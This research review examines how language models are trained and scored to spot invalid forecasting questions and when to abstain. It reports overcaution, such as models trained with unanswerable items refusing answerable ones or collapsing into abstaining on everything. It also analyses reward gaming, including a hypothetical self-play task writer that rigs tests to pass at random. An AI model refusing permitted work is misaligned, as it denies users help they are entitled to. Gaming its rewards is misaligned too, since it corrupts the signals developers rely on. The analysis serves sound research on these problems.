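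The newest models hardly need such help on these problems. With the ordinary prompt, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs, even when a load or speed was only 0.01% over the limit, and none of the 70 valid ones. The failure to reject is therefore disappearing on problems that can be shown to be impossible by calculation, but forecasting questions rarely come with a calculation that settles whether they are valid.

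### What benchmarks count as unanswerable

The broadest test is from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the question doesn't mention the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions by why a model should abstain:

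- nobody knows the answer,
- the question rests on a false premise,
- the answer may have changed since the model's training,
- the answer is a matter of opinion,
- the background information lacks a necessary detail,
- the user's intention is unclear.

The 20 models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. The models did well on questions whose answer nobody knows but struggled with the other kinds. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and versions with extra training in reasoning abstained less. The exact rates are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark, recently in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026).

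The models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows, but that category is the least useful for forecasting. Nobody knows the answer to a good forecasting question when it opens, so a forecaster who declined to answer for that reason would be no use. The questions with false premises or unclear intentions are closer to ill-posed forecasting questions, like the one about a Facebook feature that already existed or the bet about cultured meat in restaurants.

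The labels don't distinguish between these reasons. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes that they mark each question only as answerable or unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues also count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, so "5%, but the agency may close" could count as declining to answer. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a model should abstain both when information is missing and when the answer is unknown, but the two cases may not produce the same signal inside the model. A high score on one kind of unanswerable question is therefore weak evidence about performance on another.

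Benchmarks also contain far more bad questions than tournaments do. In the sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. If a model flagged 90% of bad questions and 5% of good ones, 94% of its flags would be correct in that sample, but fewer than half would be correct in a tournament where 5% of questions turn out invalid.

### Judging forecasting questions

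Few tests use actual forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues come closest to a comparison with human labels. Outside forecasters rated 149 questions that had passed the FutureSearch checks and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, although an AI agent had given all of those questions its top rating for clarity.

This measures only how many of the accepted questions were ambiguous. The outside forecasters saw none of the rejected drafts, so the results don't show what share of the ambiguous questions the agent caught or how many clear ones it rejected. Having the same forecasters rate another 150 questions from the rejected drafts, without telling them which questions were rejected, would fill most of that gap.

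The Polymarket test by Wen and colleagues did include undisputed markets, but its labels recorded disputes rather than faults in the wording. The best model barely beat chance. In both studies, models also gave a category instead of a probability, so neither study could show whether a model can tell a 5% risk of invalidity from a 40% risk.

### Invalid now and invalid later

In Kim and Jung's test, the right option is missing from the answer choices. Yang and Wang ask about beams that would already have collapsed under the stated load. A careful enough reader could find all these faults as soon as they read the question. Forecasting questions can have such faults too, but they can also be valid when they open and become invalid later.

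The three questions that the expert annulled for Bosse and colleagues include both kinds. Two were faulty from the start, and the US government shutdown later made the third invalid. Three questions are far too few to estimate how common each kind is.

A conditional pair on Metaculus is a clear example of the second kind. The parent question was whether a language model would pass a test of autonomous replication and adaptation before 2025. The child question was whether a developer would pause training because of a dangerous capability. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the "if Yes" forecast, which stood at 3%. The wording was sound, and a model given the question on the day it opened could only have estimated the chance that the condition would fail.

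Being able to detect every existing fault doesn't help a model estimate the chance that a sound question will later become invalid. Suppose a model enters 100% for Invalid when a question is already faulty and 0% when it is sound. The unemployment question is sound when it opens, so the model enters 0%, although there is a 20% chance that the agency will never publish a figure. Its expected Brier penalty for the invalidity forecast is 0.20, compared with 0.16 if it had entered 20%.

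Asking for a probability instead of a refusal isn't enough to test this, either. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) applies the Brier score to estimates of the probability that a passage contains the answer to a question. It rightly keeps these estimates separate from whether the model's own answer is correct. But a passage either contains the answer or it doesn't, so a perfect reader would always report 0% or 100%, while even a perfect reader of the unemployment question should report 20%.

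Researchers could first test such forecasts on Metaculus' conditional pairs, by asking models beforehand for the chance that Metaculus will annul each of the two child forecasts and scoring the answers. This would be easier than predicting most annulments, because the text states the condition that might fail. On the unemployment question, by contrast, a model would have to think of the budget fight without being prompted.

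## What models learn from rewards that allow a refusal or an invalid answer

Training can teach a model to avoid answering even if it has no explicit option to decline. Chandak and colleagues saw this in December 2025 when they compared rewards for OpenForecaster, a model that answers questions such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives one answer and its probability that the answer is right. When they trained it on a Brier-type score alone, it answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for accuracy cut this to about 4% and made the model more accurate.

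### Why "Unknown" cost so little

Let q be the probability that the model reports for its answer. The Brier-type score is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a true chance m of being right, the expected score is 2mq − q², which is highest at q = m, where it equals m². A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported at q = 0.1, therefore scores 0.01 on average. "Unknown" cannot be the right answer to a question that asks for a prime minister's name, so its honest probability is 0 and it scores exactly 0.

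| Reward | Guess with a 10% chance, reported at 10% | Same guess, reported at 30% | "Unknown", reported at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-type score | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Brier-type score plus accuracy | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Accuracy alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

An honest guess always earns more than "Unknown", so the model wasn't exploiting a loophole. But when a guess has only a 10% chance of being right, the difference in expected reward is very small. An overconfident guess can even score worse than "Unknown" on average, because its expected score is negative whenever the model reports more than twice the true chance. In a related test by Chandak and colleagues, the model averaged −0.009 before training, so it would have scored slightly higher by answering "Unknown" every time. Training can correct the overconfidence, but a model that has stopped guessing on hard questions rarely gets the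 rewards that would teach it to guess again.

The accuracy term fixes this by making the honest guess worth 0.11. Accuracy can't be the whole reward, though, because the reported probability would then have no effect on the reward. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on accuracy alone had a negative average Brier-type score, worse than if it had always answered "Unknown".

The training questions had been filtered for validity, so "Unknown" mostly indicated that a question was difficult. A developer who took it to mean that a question was invalid would have concluded that the model had classified 40% of the questions as flawed.

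### Choosing what the probability is about

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed the same score, written as one point for a right answer minus a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. They prove that a model maximises this score by giving the most likely answer and stating its actual probability that the answer is right.

The proof depends on the point for a right answer. Without it, an honest guess at 10% earns −0.09 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0%, earns the maximum score of 0. If a right answer is worth k points, an honest guess with probability m of being right earns km − m(1 − m) on average, which beats "Unknown" for every m only if k is at least 1. Damani and colleagues use 1, the smallest value that works, and the extra accuracy reward in OpenForecaster raises it to 2.

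If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, one point for a correct answer isn't enough to make an honest guess always score higher than an answer that is certain to be wrong. The guess scores higher only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. The log score can still be used for yes-or-no forecasts or for a three-outcome rule, because the organiser fixes the outcomes there and the model only divides probability among them. The loophole appears when the model also picks the answer its probability refers to, because it can pick one it knows is wrong.

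Damani and colleagues tested their reward on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of the questions. With a reward for correctness alone, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the gap to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy, which was 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. On six other datasets, training for correctness alone widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the penalty narrowed it to 0.21.

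A question with a missing paragraph is a bit like one that depends on a figure an agency never publishes. But the answer key still contained the original answer, so the model learned to report low confidence rather than to say that the question couldn't be answered. Its single confidence score combines missing evidence with ordinary difficulty, as a forecast does when there is no separate way to report that a question may be invalid.

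### What a cancelled question teaches

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each sampled answer's reward with the group's average. A cancelled question gives every answer the same reward, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the update. Only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still affects the update, by pulling the model back towards an earlier version of itself. Chandak and colleagues use a small penalty, and Turtel and colleagues use none.

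The model can learn from the same question if its probability that the question is invalid is scored. Suppose four sampled answers put this probability at 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If the organiser annuls the question, their negative Brier scores are −0.96, −0.90, −0.81 and −0.49, so the 30% answer scores 0.30 above the average. If the question resolves normally, the 30% answer scores 0.06 below the average. Over many similar questions, training therefore favours the 30% answer if more than about 18% of them turn out invalid.

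This works only if the sampled answers differ. A model trained only on valid questions may enter 0% for Invalid every time, so all its answers get the same bad score when a question is annulled. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of groups with identical rewards from the first step, because a model can stop learning while its other statistics look fine. A developer could first show the model worked examples with different invalidity probabilities so that its answers vary.

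### How one common step hides rare outcomes

Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* shows that this step can change which forecast training favours. In large groups, the favoured forecast is roughly each outcome's true probability divided by how much the model's scores vary when that outcome happens, with the results rescaled to add up to one.

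Suppose a question has a 20% chance of being invalid and the model's forecasts of invalidity cluster around 20%. A small change in the forecast then affects the Brier score four times as much if the question is invalid as if it is valid. Dividing 20% by four and 80% by one, then rescaling, gives about 6%, so training would push an honest model down from 20% towards 6%. At 6% the imbalance is larger, and the target falls to about 1.5%. Training would have taught the model not to report the risk, but the developer might conclude that the model can't foresee invalid questions.

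The same division would also have made "Unknown" more attractive. Suppose half the answers in a group make the same guess with 10% confidence, the other half are "Unknown", and the guess is right one time in ten. Without the division, a right guess scores 0.19 more than "Unknown" and a wrong one only 0.01 less, so guessing is slightly better on average. With the division, both gaps are the same size, so "Unknown" is better on average because it scores higher nine times out of ten.

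*AlphaBet*, Turtel and colleagues, and Chandak and colleagues all leave the division out. In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, including it made the model's probabilities worse but hardly affected how often its top outcome was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

### Proper scores that train different forecasters

Two scores can have the same best report and still produce different models, because training is finite. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with five strictly proper scores on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and tested it on another 965. Two of the scores came from the beta family, whose settings control which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

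| Training score | Brier penalty on test questions (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often the events happened. The log and Brier scores performed almost equally well overall, but the log score gave better calibration. Beta(8,8) improved calibration much less than the others. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models' answers also varied greatly in length, which may explain some of the differences.

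The choice probably matters more for forecasts of invalidity, which are usually low. Compared with Beta(1,1), which is equivalent to the Brier score, Beta(2,8) penalizes a small error near 8% about three times as heavily. Beta(8,8) penalizes it less than a thousandth as heavily, so a model would have almost no incentive to distinguish a 4% risk from a 12% risk. Turtel and colleagues didn't test forecasts of invalidity, but their formulas apply to any yes-or-no event.

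They also limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that the worst log score was about −6.9. Applying the same limits to the predicted probability that a question is invalid would prevent infinite penalties with little loss of accuracy, since few questions have a risk below 0.1%.

### Adding unanswerable questions to the training set

Researchers have trained models on questions with no answer, but mostly in maths. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) first gave four models ordinary training on solvable competition problems, which made all four less likely to refuse unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

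They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model, o3-mini, had made these by deleting a necessary number, for example, or adding an impossible condition. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals on altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
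| Refusals on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (harder maths) | 72% | 72% |

A small share of unanswerable problems was therefore enough to restore refusals and raise them well above their original level. The jump on factual questions is less impressive than it looks, because answerable questions were tested only in maths. Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that refused them all would have scored 100%.

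The reward also encourages some needless refusals. It gives 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else, so refusing an answerable problem scores the same as answering it wrongly. Under the earlier rule for flags, with no penalty for a false flag, the model should refuse when the odds that a problem is unanswerable exceed its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable.

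If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones, it should refuse every problem that it has less than an 11% chance of solving. With 30% unanswerable, that threshold rises to 43%, and with 50% the model should refuse everything. Real models can partly tell which problems are flawed, so they don't refuse that often. But when Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems to 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for one model and from 36% to 25% for another. They don't report needless refusals separately, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from them.

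Some answerable problems were also labeled unanswerable. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that o3-mini had succeeded in making the problem unanswerable 87% of the time. Some of the rest could still be solved, so the model being trained was rewarded for refusing them.

Forecasting tournaments annul about 3% to 10% of their questions, and the low end of that range may be too few to teach a model to refuse. When only 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, refusals barely rose. At 10%, three of the four models learned to refuse, but the smallest needed 30%. A developer could add invalid questions and then correct the model's reported odds for their increased share, as with repeated copies of invalid questions.

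### Refusals of good questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured needless refusals. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions of which roughly 30% were unanswerable, and varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

| Training | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
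| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| With them, no penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| With them, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| With them, penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Before training, the model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were not a useful sign that a question was invalid. Training with the full penalty taught it to tell the two apart, but it still refused one answerable question in five, and its accuracy was ten percentage points below that of the model trained only on answerable questions. If 8% of the questions in a tournament were invalid and the model refused at the same rates, fewer than a quarter of its refusals would be correct.

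Liang and colleagues also rewarded the model for explaining what was missing. On an unanswerable question, a bare refusal earned 0.3 and a refusal with the right explanation earned 1. The final model refused and gave the right explanation on 55% of unanswerable questions. Before this training, they showed the model worked examples of good refusals. Without that stage, the model still refused 65% of unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. A model can therefore learn to refuse many of the right questions without being able to explain what is missing. For forecasting, a developer could compare the model's explanation with the organiser's stated reason for an annulment, which would make it harder to earn full reward by flagging every difficult question.

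Their definition of "unanswerable" would need to change first. It leaves out questions whose meaning is unclear, which are a major source of annulments. It also includes questions whose answer nobody can know yet, as is the case for every good forecasting question.

Other researchers reward abstention for plain lack of knowledge, and there the model can end up abstaining on everything. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared this reward with others on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

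| Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| The reward in *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Under the 1, 0 and −1 reward, a model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, so it will lose some right answers by abstaining when the chance is, say, 40%. But Gao and colleagues also found a problem in training. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the update favours abstaining, and the model often ends up abstaining on every question. All its rewards are then the same, so it can't learn to answer again.

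A flag for invalid questions could fail in the same way. If a wrong forecast scores worse than a false flag, groups that contain only flags and bad forecasts will push the model towards flagging, even on valid questions. Asking the model for a probability that the question is invalid alongside its forecast avoids this problem, because the model still has to forecast.

Gao and colleagues fix the collapse by rewarding abstention only when none of the sampled answers is right. *TIAR* (2026) and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) similarly adjust the reward for abstaining according to the model's success rate. This makes sense for factual questions, but it ties abstention even more closely to difficulty. In forecasting, it would also reward abstention after every upset. If all eight samples named the favourite and the underdog won, the developer would treat the question as one the model should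 have declined.

Refusals can also spread to other kinds of question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on short questions refused about 30% of the questions in FactScore, a test of long factual answers. The paper treats this as healthy caution because the alternative was often an unsupported claim. A forecaster that declined 30% of valid questions would be much less useful, since even an uncertain forecast can help its user.

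### An option that gives nothing away

Kim and Jung and Moon found that changing the replies a prompt allows can sharply change how often models decline. Training can make this sensitivity worse. If the "Invalid" option appears only on invalid questions, the model can earn full reward by choosing it whenever it appears, without reading the question.

In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe a way to prevent this. Their model chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. They add an abstention option to some training questions but remove the correct answer only from those where abstaining is right. Because the option also appears on questions that still include the correct answer, its presence doesn't reveal whether to choose it.

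Shi and colleagues similarly add the instruction about "I don't know" to every problem. For a forecaster, the simplest version is to put the Invalid box on every question, even those almost certain to resolve. The invalid questions should also look like the valid ones. If they all come from rejected drafts, for example, a model could learn to recognise the style of the drafts instead of their faults.

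### When a model also writes the questions

In self-play, one model writes tasks and another, or a copy of the same one, tries to solve them. The writer usually gets a higher reward for harder tasks, which can also reward it for flawed ones. *Search Self-play* (2025) sets the writer's reward to 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. Under that formula alone, a question with a wrong answer key gets the maximum reward, because no attempt matches the key.

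According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common defence is to reward only tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. *WIST* (2026) gives the highest reward when half the attempts succeed and penalises invalid questions, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds reward terms that discourage malformed tasks.

A task writer rewarded only for tasks that are sometimes solved can still get that reward by making success random. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a writer that plants bugs in software for a solver to fix. If the writer can also change the tests, it can make them pass at random, at a rate it chooses, whatever the solver does. With eight attempts per task and the reward rule in *CompassPlay*, a test that passes 26% of the time gives the writer an average reward of 0.65, the highest for any fixed pass rate. Banning randomness doesn't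 solve the problem, because the writer could make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code, which is just as unpredictable.

This argument is theoretical and does not describe what a model did in training. The paper adds that a writer unaware of its setting might never design such a task, however intelligent it was. The paper still recommends basing tasks on real code or documents and keeping the writer close to its original instructions.

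A question writer rewarded for difficulty could easily earn that reward with questions whose answers nobody can predict. It could ask for the last digit of a stock index at closing time, which is a valid question. It could also write ambiguous criteria, which can make the answer just as unpredictable if the resolver could rule either way. The creator of Augur's flawed markets profited in a similar way from misleading expiry dates. Rewarding only questions that resolve validly would remove the reward for ambiguity if the resolver annulled ambiguous questions, but the automatic resolvers tested so far miss many invalid ones.

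Some pipelines would hide the ambiguity completely. *D²Evo* (2026) has no answer key for its generated questions, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver reads an ambiguous question one way in five of eight attempts and another way in the other three, the question appears to have a correct answer and a success rate of 63%. That makes it look moderately difficult, which is the kind of question the writer is supposed to produce.

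Random outcomes also do more harm than cancelled questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the strength of the update depends on how evenly the group is split. With eight attempts, the strength is proportional to 0.5 if four succeed, 0.33 if one succeeds, and zero if all or none do. A test that passes at random often produces a mixed group and therefore a strong update, even though the solver has nothing to learn from it.

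### No three-outcome forecaster yet

No published experiment seems to have trained a forecaster on a three-outcome rule or scored it separately on invalidity. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used 100,000 questions, all true-or-false. The other forecasters described here trained on questions filtered for validity. The survey by Xu and colleagues defines the task without an invalid outcome, even for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

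*AlphaBet* comes closest. It trains a model to spread probability over a list of outcomes, using a Brier score that covers every outcome, without dividing by the standard deviation. Its 1,028 training events include questions with more than two options. Adding Invalid to each list would require no new mathematics, but the question set would have to include some annulled questions.

The main difficulty would be finding invalid questions that are correctly labelled. Each training run by Turtel and colleagues used 6,400 questions, with 32 in each of 200 steps. If 8% were invalid and correctly labelled, a run would include about 510 of them, or two or three per step. If the share were only 0.3%, the proportion that the FutureSearch resolver annulled, a run would include about 19, and most steps would have none.
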